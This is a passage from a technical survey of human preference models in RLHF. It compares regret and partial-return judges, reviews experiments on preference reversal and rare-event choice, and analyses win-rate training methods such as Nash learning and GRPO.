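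Knox and colleagues also prove that partial return is not identifiable if the judge makes no errors. In their example, a safe action always gives 0, and a risky action gives either a win or −10 with equal probability. On average, the risky action is better by 0.5 if the win is worth 11 and worse by 0.5 if it is worth 9. In both cases, a judge of partial return ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so the comparisons cannot show which action is better. A judge of regret ranks both risky runs above the safe one when the win is worth 11 and below it when the win is worth 9.

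The running example has the same obstacle. Comparing actions by regret avoids it because the judge has already weighed the win against the loss. The learner can identify the best action from these comparisons only because the judge already knew it.

Comparisons based on partial return leave two other things undetermined, even when judges make errors. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step does not affect a comparison between segments of equal length, but it can change the best policy in a task that the agent can finish early. For example, the agent should hurry to the goal if each step gives a reward of −1, but stay away from it if each step gives +1. If segments contain only one step, the comparisons also provide no information about the discount factor.

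Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if people judge by regret but a developer assumes partial return, the fitted "reward" is an estimate of the optimal advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is regret with its sign reversed. In the running example, the developer would learn a score of 0 for action 1 and −0.81 for action 2, and would choose correctly. In general, treating the exact advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policies, because the best action in each state scores 0 and every other action scores less. The agent can take the highest-scoring action without further planning.

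This result can fail if estimation errors leave the best score in some state slightly above or below zero. An agent that plans ahead may then find a loop of states that appears to earn a small reward on every pass. Still, the result may help explain why the usual assumption works well in practice even if it describes people poorly.

### How people judged routes in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with people recruited online, using a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each move, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned the rules by driving the van, with rewards described as sums of money, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 comparisons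 from 50 people remained.

The researchers measured fit by cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(probability the model gave the person's answer). A model that always gives 50% scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57%. The difference is modest, but the values of the first and last states clearly mattered. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the segment that left the van in a better position relative to its start, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

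When trained on roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model also reached near-optimal behaviour more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The test somewhat favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected a second round of comparisons solely to improve its results.

This study is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards shown in a segment, but it doesn't test whether they overlook bad luck, because every move in the game had a certain result. Under that condition, the regret model and the change-in-expected-return model predict the same answers, though they disagree about an unlucky run of action 1. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the researcher asks.

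### Separating goals from beliefs about the future

The regret model assumes that the judge understands the environment correctly. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example where the judge does not. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares two segments. In one, the robot takes a single step and ends at the left edge of a grid, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. A person who wrongly believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right may prefer the first. A learner that assumes the person judges by regret and has correct beliefs would conclude that the person assigns a large reward to the left edge.

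Marklund and Van Roy instead fit the bootstrapped return, treating the reward function r and the judge's estimate V̂ as separate unknowns. The false belief then ends up in V̂, which the learner discards before planning with r and its own knowledge of the environment. They prove that this recovers the person's goals under two assumptions. First, the person's preferences between probability distributions over endless trajectories must follow some reward function. Second, the person must prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it, and that imagined future must settle into the same long-run pattern wherever the segment ends.

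The theorem covers judges who make no errors. It is compatible with the results on partial return, despite seeming to contradict them, because it uses comparisons of segments of every length. A long segment can pass through the same choice many times, so how often each outcome occurs in it can reflect that outcome's probability. Suppose the running example restarted after each run. At ε = 0.1, a segment with one rare outcome and nine common ones would collect 18.1, against 10 for ten runs of action 2. If the rare reward were 1.5 instead of 10, the first segment would collect only 9.6, and the judge would prefer the second. The judge is in effect comparing batches of runs, which isn't possible when the process ends after one choice.

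The method also doesn't make action 1 win more votes. A judge who compares bootstrapped returns still prefers action 2 to an unlucky run of action 1, as the table above shows for the change in expected return. The learner has to recover the reward function and then do the averaging itself, as P2R does.

In simulations on a 5 × 5 grid, two judges wanted the robot to reach the same corner but disagreed about whether it could pass through walls. The learner recovered their shared reward function from either judge's comparisons of three-step segments. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the judge's estimates of the future, V̂, were larger relative to the rewards. Comparing segments that end in the same state avoids much of this slowdown, because V̂ is then the same for both segments and cancels.

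Marklund and Van Roy also consider what happens if the learner is wrong about the kind of judge it has. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return still succeeds if the judge uses partial return, for which V̂ is zero everywhere. If the judge uses regret, the learner succeeds only if the judge's beliefs about the environment are correct. The judges in these results are idealised, and no people took part.

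### Asking people to judge in a particular way

If people can judge either decisions or outcomes, a developer could try to influence which they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with variants of the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In one experiment, they displayed each segment's partial return or regret. In others, they taught people to calculate one of these scores, or changed only the wording of the question. In each experiment, they checked whether the intended preference model predicted people's answers better than it predicted a control group's.

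| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach the score | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach the score, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | None |
| Change the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |
| Change the question, game with chance | 10 | – | Small, not significant |

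Teaching people to calculate regret did not carry over to a second game with different rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. The training also had less room to change people's answers, because the control group's answers already fitted regret fairly well. Answers that better fitted what people had been taught did not always produce a better reward function. When people were taught to judge by partial return in the original game, their answers led to comparatively poor policies, which the researchers attribute to limits on what can be learned from partial return.

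The last row of the table matters most for preference reversal because it is the only one involving chance. The grid contained tunnels that moved the vehicle to another tunnel at random. Entering one was a good decision far from the goal and a bad one close to it. One group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should favour regret. Another answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which should favour the change in expected return. Neither question moved people significantly towards its intended model, and the second moved them significantly towards regret. With ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but it gives little reason to rely on a change of wording to make judges disregard luck.

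Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of judgement. For a lottery, judgements of outcomes show that winning is better than losing, and judgements of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake. In the running example at ε = 0.1, comparisons of outcomes show only that the rare reward exceeds 1. If judges also say that action 1 was the better decision, a learner that knows the odds and the other two rewards can conclude that the rare reward exceeds 1.9.

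### What judges expect of the agent

Regret measures each action against optimal later choices, but the agent may not make them. In the farm example, a judge who expects the courier to stop for the second parcel will prefer the road to the pass. If the courier always drives past the farm, the pass was the better choice.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, therefore replace the optimal policy in the regret formula with the policy that the judge imagines the agent will follow. They argue that judges should ideally have in mind the best policy that training can actually produce, which may be far from optimal. They also prove that if a judge is wrong by δ about the value of one action in one state, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return, where γ is the discount factor. The proof assumes error-free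 judgements and a policy that respects all of them.

A simulation on a 7 × 7 grid with cliffs tested the effect of such beliefs by varying how often the agent moved at random and how often simulated judges thought it did. When the agent moved at random half of the time, judges who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 for judges who expected no random moves and favoured routes close to the cliffs. When the agent never moved at random, judges who knew this produced 7.92, against 3.47 for judges who expected random moves half of the time. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, judges who expected no random moves produced a higher return (3.11) than judges who had the rate right (1.47).

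Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether real people's beliefs affect their answers. One group first watched a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. The researchers recruited 259 people and, after attention checks and balancing, analysed 46 in each group. They used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

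Both groups judged the same clips, but people who had first seen one short video of the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen one of the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). A random member of the crash group was more cautious than a random member of the good-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers recommend showing annotators representative examples of the agent's current behaviour, and warn that choosing examples selectively would amount to manipulation.

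### Regret in training language models

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies regret to step-by-step reasoning. It defines a step's regret as the best policy's value just before that step, minus the expected value of taking the step and then continuing with the policy that produced the text. Its method, RePO, scores each step partly by how the rest of the response departs from the policy being trained. To limit computation, RePO estimates that departure from the single continuation in the data.

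With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, RePO won 36.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark after a correction for length, compared with 23.9% for Direct Preference Optimization and 34.7% for KTO, a method based on a psychological theory of gains and losses. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, KTO did better than RePO, by 30.4% to 27.1%. The results suggest that regret is a useful training signal. They don't test whether people judge by regret, because the training data consisted of synthetic comparisons and pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical problems.

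Kim and colleagues base the case for regret as a description of people on psychological work about how people imagine the future and compare results with what might have happened. They argue that people often prefer a decision with a lower payoff if it would have turned out well in most plausible cases. A person judging this way would prefer action 2, because it gives 1 in every case and action 1 usually gives less. The regret formula ranks action 1 higher only because it weights the rare branch by the size of its payoff.

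### What the judge has to know

A judge will prefer an unlucky run of action 1 only if their estimates of the rare branch's probability and reward are roughly correct. The table shows how low each estimate can be before the judge switches to action 2, if the judge is right about everything else.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of the rare branch | 10% | 10% |
| Believed chance at which the judge switches | 1.1% | 9.1% |
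| True reward in the rare branch | 10 | 10 |
| Believed reward at which the judge switches | 1.9 | 9.1 |

A judge could underestimate the chance by a factor of nine at ε = 0.1 and still choose correctly, but at ε = 0.9 a judge who puts the chance at 8% will prefer action 2 in every error-free comparison. Asking the same judge again cannot correct this, because the judge makes the same mistake each time. If judges hold different beliefs, the vote depends on whether most of them put the chance above 9.1%.

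People who learn the odds by watching a few runs may also never see the rare branch. A learner that can run the process thousands of times will usually estimate the odds better than its judges, which is a reason to ask people only about outcomes and leave the averaging to the learner. But the learner must then estimate how much better the rare outcome is, and single comparisons measure large gaps poorly.

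Showing judges the regret of each run would spare them the calculation, but a developer who can compute regret already has the reward function and does not need their comparisons. It is more practical to tell judges the odds and let them decide how much each outcome is worth. They would then be choosing between a gamble and a sure gain, and people do not always choose the option with the higher average.

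## How people choose between a sure gain and a rare large one

Psychologists and economists have studied this kind of choice since at least the 1970s, mostly with small sums of money. People's answers depend on whether the experimenter asks them to choose or to name a price, and on how they learn the odds.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest sum, and the other had a lower chance of winning a larger one. In one pair, the first bet had an 80% chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $0.50. The second had a 10% chance of winning $40 and otherwise lost $1. Both are worth $3.10 on average, but if both were played, the first would have the better outcome 90% of the time.

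Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. They then saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Price requested | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
| Bets played for money | No | No | Yes |
| Share of choices that went to the likely bet | 51% | 53% | 57% |
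| After choosing the likely bet: higher price on the large-prize bet | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| After choosing the large-prize bet: higher price on the likely bet | 6% | 27% | 11% |

If careless answers were the only cause, the two kinds of inconsistency would be equally common. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 people put a higher price on the large-prize bet every time they had chosen the bet with the better chance of winning.

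Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Selling prices for the large-prize bets in the first experiment averaged $3.56 above expected value, although no bet was worth more than $4.45. Buying prices were much lower, which helps explain why the second experiment produced fewer inconsistencies between prices and choices. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, and one participant said they picked the bet that was "more sure to produce some points for me".

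The second experiment used 49 pairs of bets, in which the larger prize was between 1.3 and 100 times the smaller. As this ratio rose, more people priced the large-prize bet above the other (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). Their choices resembled outcome comparisons, which also don't depend on the size of a win. Ignoring prize size was not a mistake here, because the bets in each pair had matching expected values.

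After the third experiment, the researchers interviewed 11 people who had given inconsistent answers and tried to persuade them to change their answers. If necessary, they explained how someone could exploit the inconsistency. Suppose a person prices the large-prize bet at 7 and the likely bet at 4, but would rather play the likely one. An opponent could sell them the large-prize bet for 7, swap it for the likely bet, buy that back for 4, making a profit of 3, and then repeat the cycle. Six people changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about this scheme. The other two refused to change their answers.

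In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that the effect extends beyond students to casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, but the effect persisted. They reported a stronger effect when people had money at stake, though economists have since questioned the measure behind that conclusion.

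Psychologists call this gap between choice and price "preference reversal". In it, one person answers two questions inconsistently. When the two bets have the same expected value, neither answer is wrong on average. The reversal in the two-step example occurs even when the judge is consistent and makes no errors.

The pricing results suggest that if a developer asked judges to put a value on each action in the running example, they would probably value action 1 more highly. That is correct here, but they might do the same if the rare reward were too small to justify it. Judges seem to have trouble adjusting for the odds, so the problem need not arise when a judge values a single known outcome and leaves the odds to the learner.

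### Reading the odds and sampling outcomes

Lichtenstein and Slovic told participants the odds, but in everyday life people often have to learn them from experience, which can lead to very different choices. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested six problems on 100 students in Israel. Half of the students read a description of each option's outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option, and each click showed a random outcome of that option. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for money. Each student received three of the problems, so every percentage below comes from 25 people.

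The table lists the option with the higher average payoff first. Every gamble pays 0 unless the stated outcome occurs, and the win rates are calculated from the odds.

| Higher average | Lower average | Win rate of the higher-average option | Chose it when told the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (10%) | 3 for sure | 10% | 48% | 20% |
| −3 for sure | −32 (10%) | 10% | 64% | 28% |
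| 32 (2.5%) | 3 (25%) | 39% | 64% | 12% |
| 4 (20%) | 3 (25%) | 50% | 64% | 44% |
| 4 (80%) | 3 for sure | 80% | 36% | 88% |
| −3 for sure | −4 (80%) | 80% | 28% | 56% |

The first problem is almost the running example with ε = 0.9. Dividing its payoffs by three gives 10.67 or 0 against a sure 1, compared with 10 or 0.1 against a sure 1 in the running example. The 25 people who knew the odds split nearly evenly. With so few people, the true share choosing the gamble could plausibly range from about 30% to 70%, so it is unclear which action a large panel of such judges would select. People who sampled chose the sure gain over the gamble by four to one.

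The second problem turns the gains into losses, so it resembles Yu's rare disaster. Most people who read the odds took the sure loss of 3, but 72% of those who sampled took the gamble that could lose 32.

Five of the six problems have an option that wins most outcome comparisons. In all five, most people who sampled chose that option. Among those who read the odds, a majority chose it only in the first problem, by 52% to 48%. Sampling therefore improved choices in the last two problems, where the better option also wins most comparisons.

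According to Hertwig and colleagues, people who read the odds chose as if rare events were more likely than they are, while people who sampled chose as if rare events were less likely. The first pattern matches the assumption in prospect theory, an influential account of choice under risk. An earlier experiment, in which people chose repeatedly and saw the result each time, produced similar percentages on the same six problems (a correlation of 0.93).

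### How small samples hide rare outcomes

People drew a median of only 15 times per problem, or about seven times per option. Seven is also the smallest batch size that favours action 1 in the running example. A 32 has about an even chance of appearing in seven draws from the first gamble, but 18 of the 25 people never saw one. If everyone had drawn seven times, only about half would be expected to miss it, so some of them probably drew fewer times, and the group may also have been unlucky.

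The outcomes people happened to see strongly affected their choices. People chose the option with a rare, attractive outcome 23% of the time when that outcome came up less often than its odds implied, and 58% of the time when it came up at least as often as expected. People who had read the odds chose it about 60% of the time on average.

Small samples can lead more people to underestimate a rare outcome's probability than to overestimate it, even though the estimates are unbiased on average. In one of Hertwig and colleagues' illustrations, 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option in which one outcome has a 10% chance. About 392 of them see that outcome fewer than the expected two times, and about 323 see it more than twice. The overestimates are larger, which keeps the average correct, but in a vote each person counts equally regardless of the size of their error.

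Researchers disagree about whether sampling error alone explains the difference between the two groups. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's proposal that it does, and argue for a further cause. Hertwig and colleagues also consider whether people give too much weight to their latest draws. The 58% figure fits the sampling explanation but doesn't settle the question. The people in that group had on average seen the rare outcome more often than its odds implied, so they might have given it too little weight and still chosen it.

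If people underweight rare outcomes only because they don't see them, a developer could solve the problem by showing judges a batch in which each outcome appears in proportion to its true probability. That might not be enough if people also discount the rare outcomes they do see.

Experience with many cases can have a similar effect. Hertwig and colleagues compare parents who read that a vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000 with doctors who have given it many times and rarely, if ever, seen a seizure. An annotator who has watched hundreds of an agent's runs may be in the doctors' position and take a rare failure less seriously than someone who has only read the failure rate.

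### Do people choose the most probable winner?

People who know the odds could still choose whichever option is more likely to give the better outcome. Like majority voting, this rule can produce cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for such cycles among 100 students at the University of Warwick. They used 11 sets of three options, each with three equally likely payoffs in pounds. The students saw every pair twice, and one randomly selected question determined their payment.

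Ten of the sets included a choice between a fixed or almost fixed amount and a gamble with a higher average that paid more only one time in three. The eleventh set, a control, also had such a pair, but its gamble usually paid nothing. All of these pairs are preference reversals in the sense used here, because the option with the higher average wins only a third of the time. The gamble has the higher average when the amount it can gain over the sure amount is more than twice the amount it can fall short.

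| Sure amount | Gamble (equal chances) | Average of the gamble | Gain divided by loss | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21, 6, 6 | 11 | 6.5 | 76.5% |
| 6 | 16, 4, 4 | 8 | 5 | 68% |
| 5 | 20, 2, 2 | 8 | 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 27, 5, 5 | 12.33 | 3.4 | 64.5% |
| 8 | 20, 4, 4 | 9.33 | 3 | 34% |
| 10 | 30, 3, 3 | 12 | 2.9 | 28.5% |
| 7 (control) | 28, 0, 0 | 9.33 | 3 | 9% |

A judge who compared single outcomes without error would favour the gamble one third of the time in every row. Across the ten main sets, the students took the gamble in 993 of 2,000 choices. They took it more often when it offered a large gain for a small loss, so they considered the sizes of the gain and loss as well as the odds. Telling judges the odds would therefore have removed the reversal in some of these decisions but not in others. The control suggests that people particularly dislike a gamble that usually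 pays nothing.

The fourth row comes from the set with the most cycles. Its third option pays 15 two times in three and 3 otherwise. Someone who chose the most probable winner would prefer that option to the sure 10, the sure 10 to the 27 gamble, and the 27 gamble to the 15 gamble. The majority chose the opposite in each pair, so their choices also form a cycle, but in the reverse direction: 71.5% favoured the sure 10 over the 15 gamble, 64.5% favoured the 27 gamble over the sure 10, and 73% favoured the 15 gamble over the 27 gamble.

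Individual students' choices also formed cycles, in 26.5% of their sets of three answers across the ten main sets. Cycles in the direction opposite to the one the most-probable-winner rule predicts outnumbered cycles in the predicted direction by 19 to 7. The 26.5% total is weak evidence on its own, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles and random answers would produce them 25% of the time. Repeated answers are better evidence. In the set with the 27 gamble, 26 of the 100 students gave the same opposite-direction cycle both times, and nobody repeated the predicted cycle.

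Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used the repetitions to separate mistakes from real preferences. Birnbaum assumed that each person's true preferences stay the same, so a changed answer to the same question must involve an error, and used the frequency of such changes to estimate how many people truly hold each pattern. An estimated 51% truly held the opposite-direction cycle in the set with the 27 gamble, as did 34% and 38% in two other sets. The 51% is less certain because the model fitted that set poorly, with 33 people abandoning the cycle on the second round and only 13 switching to it. Evidence for the most-probable-winner cycle was much weaker, and Birnbaum rejected the rule as a general description of how people choose. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, accepted that the evidence for the opposite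 cycle was more convincing.

That direction is more consistent with regret theory, in which people give extra weight to large differences between what they get and what they could have had. The theory can therefore favour a gamble with a rare large prize more strongly than expected return does. (Regret here concerns outcomes, unlike the regret used earlier to score an agent's decisions.)

Even these cycles may be uncommon. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) describes an earlier study in which 22 people answered each question 60 times. One person's answers fitted the most-probable-winner rule, and six others showed some cycles. In the paper's own experiment, 220 people judged each choice four times, and only about 3% of preferences were cyclic after correcting for error.

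Some people in the 2023 experiment also seemed to look for the safe option without comparing the payoffs. They chose the option with the narrower range even when the other paid at least as much in every outcome and more in some. Among people who generally preferred safe gambles, between 28% and 45% did this, again after correction for error. A few judges might therefore prefer action 2 even if the common branch of action 1 paid just as much.

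Butler and Pogrebna also found that people's choice between two options can change when a third is present. The students compared the options in each set in pairs and also ranked all three together. In the set with the 27 gamble, they preferred the gamble to the sure 10 in 129 of 200 direct choices. In 97 of those 129 cases, they put the sure 10 above the gamble when they ranked all three. A developer who collects rankings of several responses and splits them into pairs could therefore get a different majority from one who asks about each pair directly.

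### From choosing a gamble to judging an agent

The people in these experiments chose before they knew the results, whereas a judge who compares two trajectories has already seen how both turned out. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because of a bad result that the decision-maker could not have foreseen. A judge with this bias would mark down an unlucky run of action 1 even after hearing the odds. Asking the judge to compare the actions before showing any runs would prevent this.

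The participants were also mostly students who chose for themselves and kept their small winnings. Annotators usually judge outcomes that affect someone else, which may make them more or less cautious. None of these experiments concerned the behaviour of an AI system, so the percentages are not predictions for annotators.

The effects still give a developer reason to expect different answers to different questions about the same decision. In a case like the ε = 0.9 variant, judges who watched a few runs of each action would probably favour action 2, those who read the odds might split evenly, and those who put a price on each action would probably favour action 1. One person might answer each of the three questions differently, but none of these studies put all three to the same people. Lichtenstein and Slovic compared choices and prices from the same people, while Hertwig and colleagues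 compared different groups.

Hiring more judges would make the answer to each question more precise but would not make the three answers agree. A developer could check for this problem by asking judges about a small sample of decisions in all three forms. If the answers differ, the developer has more reason to ask judges only about outcomes and calculate the averages.

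## Training methods that maximise the win rate

A developer can skip the reward model and train a policy directly to win comparisons. If one policy beats every other, that policy is the target. If majority preferences form a cycle, no single plan beats all the others, and the usual target is the von Neumann winner, a possibly randomised policy that has a win rate of at least one half against every other policy.

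### A game between two policies

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, derive this idea from a two-player game. Each player chooses an action without seeing the other's choice, and a judge compares one outcome of each. The winner gains 1 and the loser pays 1, so the average payoff of action a against action b is

P(a, b) = 2 × (win rate of a against b) − 1

A player may also choose at random, taking each action a with probability w(a). These probabilities form a von Neumann winner if

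Σ w(a) · P(a, b) ≥ 0 for every action b

The game is the same for both players and one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither can guarantee an average above zero. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some way of choosing actions at random guarantees an average of at least zero, so a von Neumann winner always exists. If there is a majority-preferred action, it is the only von Neumann winner.

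In the running example, P(1, 2) = 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A policy that takes action 1 with probability w has an average payoff of −0.8w against action 2, which is negative unless w is zero. The von Neumann winner therefore always takes action 2, for either value of ε.

The cycle of three actions with equal means has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors, so the von Neumann winner takes each action one third of the time. If the first action's 9 becomes 90, the mixture stays the same and has an expected return of 14, although the first action alone has an expected return of 32.

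The von Neumann winner for the five plans in the stake-growing chain takes plans 0 to 4 with probabilities of 11.1%, 3.5%, 22.7%, 14.0% and 48.7%. Its expected return is 1.73, compared with 2.07 for plan 4.

Dudík and colleagues prefer this criterion to the Borda score because adding a copy of an existing option can change which option has the highest Borda score. Plan 2 has the highest score of the five plans, but listing plan 0 twice puts plan 1 ahead of plan 2, by 56.6% to 55.7%. The von Neumann winner would stay the same, except that the two copies would split plan 0's share.

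### Finding the winner by self-play

Self-play trains a policy against a copy of itself. Dudík and colleagues use a version called sparring, in which two copies of a learning algorithm each pick an action, a judge compares the outcomes, and each copy treats its win or loss as a reward. If the algorithm works against an opponent that keeps changing, each copy's average behaviour over all of training approaches a von Neumann winner. The average matters when preferences form a cycle, because the latest policies may keep moving around the cycle.

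In the running example, action 2's average payoff is 0.8 higher than action 1's whatever the opponent does, so both copies settle on action 2.

Wang and colleagues extend the game to decisions with several steps. Each player runs a separate copy of the decision process, and the judge compares the two trajectories. If the judge's preference depends only on the final states, the players can learn independently, using existing algorithms for processes whose rewards change over time. A conversation meets this condition if its state includes all the text so far, because the final state is then the whole conversation. But there are so many possible conversations that we can learn little about language models from guarantees for small processes.

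### Why developers might avoid a reward model

The main argument for these methods is that a reward model cannot represent a cycle. Cycles can arise systematically, even when every annotator is consistent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes three equally large groups of annotators who rank three responses as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, respectively. A reward model fitted only to comparisons of A with B and B with C would put A first. Leaving out a different pair would put a different response first.

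Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They also model at least three labelers who rank n responses partly at random. As n grows, the probability of at least one cycle quickly approaches one. The probability that some response wins a majority against every other response falls roughly as 1/√n with three labelers and as 1/n with any even number. These rates assume a limit on how strongly labelers can favour any option, so they may not apply to questions with one clearly correct answer.

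Chance in the environment and disagreement between judges can produce the same win rates. Action 1's 10% win rate could come from one judge and a process with a rare branch, as in the running example, or from a process without chance in which one judge in ten prefers action 1. A method that uses only the win rate treats the two cases alike.

Maximising the win rate and maximising reward lead to the same policy if judges favour higher returns and transitions are deterministic, because the trajectory with the highest return then beats every other. Even with chance, the two aims agree if every return is either 0 or 1. If one policy succeeds with probability p and another with probability q, the first has a win rate of

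p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2

so the policy that succeeds more often also wins more often. Sriraman and Block note this agreement for binary rewards, which are common in mathematics and programming, where a checker marks each answer as right or wrong. A reversal needs returns of at least three different sizes, such as the 10, 1 and 0.9 of the running example.

### Nash learning and related methods

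Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which applies the two-player game to language models. A neural network first learns to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Two policies then compete to produce the preferred response, with a penalty for moving far from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

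Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, set out the solution beside that of ordinary reward training. For a response y,

Nash learning: π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(win rate of y against π / β)

Reward training: π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(reward of y / β)

where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. The next table applies both formulas to the running example, with the action value as the reward and a reference that takes each action half of the time.

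| Penalty β | Chance of action 1, Nash learning | Chance of action 1, reward training, ε = 0.1 | Chance of action 1, reward training, ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 69% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 99.97% | 71% |

The two methods' results differ more when the penalty is weaker. Nash learning gives the same result for both values of ε because action 1's win rate is 10% in both cases.

Without the penalty, Nash learning produces a von Neumann winner. Liu and colleagues prove that this winner mixes several responses exactly when no single response is preferred to every other by a majority. They see this as an advantage because the model still gives some answers that only a minority prefers.

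Two methods share the name self-play preference optimisation. SPO trains a single policy, using its recent trajectories as opponents. In Yu's implementation, a queue holds the last 64 trajectories, and each trajectory's score is its average result against the queue, from −1 to 1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses this score as the reward, split evenly over the steps. The other method, SPPO, trains language models on comparisons of responses. The same idea extends to multi-turn conversations if the judge compares complete conversations, but splitting the score evenly then gives helpful and harmful turns in the same conversation equal credit.

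Pásztor and colleagues list seven further variants and propose a new one in which the players take turns. A Leader gives a response, and a Follower sees it and tries to beat it. The Leader therefore needs a response that is hard to beat, and without a penalty it gains nothing by choosing at random. In the running example, both players would take action 2. Among the five plans, the Leader would choose plan 3, whose worst defeat is the narrowest, and the Follower would answer with plan 4. If the Follower kept improving on its own answers, it would cycle through all five plans. In experiments with language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Follower's responses beat those of models trained with a reward model or with Nash learning, while the Leader did about as well as the Nash policy.

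### How GRPO can turn rewards into wins

A training method can ignore the size of a win even when it receives numerical rewards. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response i the signal

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with positive signals more likely and those with negative signals less likely. In a group of two, each reward lies half the gap from the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also half the gap, always gives the better response +1 and the worse one −1. In an example from the 2025 paper *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 become +1 and −1. Adding two worse responses to the group reduces the difference between the first two signals from 2.0 to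 about 0.89.

In the running example, suppose a group contains one sample from each action. Action 1's signal is +1 in the rare branch and −1 otherwise, which averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Without dividing by the standard deviation, its signal would be half the difference in reward, which averages 0.405 at ε = 0.1 and 0.045 at ε = 0.9. The division therefore reverses the direction of training, because it scales the win of 9 and the losses of 0.1 to the same size.

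Vojnovic and Yun show that for groups of two, GRPO's objective, apart from the penalty term, matches that of Nash learning up to constants. Their derivation also covers random rewards. For very large groups, the objective becomes the expected reward divided by a standard deviation that is the same for every response to the prompt, which favours action 1. *SocialRL* reaches a similar conclusion for tasks with several turns. The 2026 paper proves that after rescaling, the bias in GRPO's average update shrinks in proportion to one over the group size.

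The group may have to be large, however. If the policy takes each action half of the time and ε = 0.1, action 1's average signal is about −0.5 in groups of eight and becomes positive only in groups of more than about 33. The required size also grows as the policy takes action 1 less often. In a group of G samples with only one from action 1, that sample gets √(G − 1) in the rare branch and −√(G − 1) otherwise, for an average of

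−0.8 · √(G − 1)

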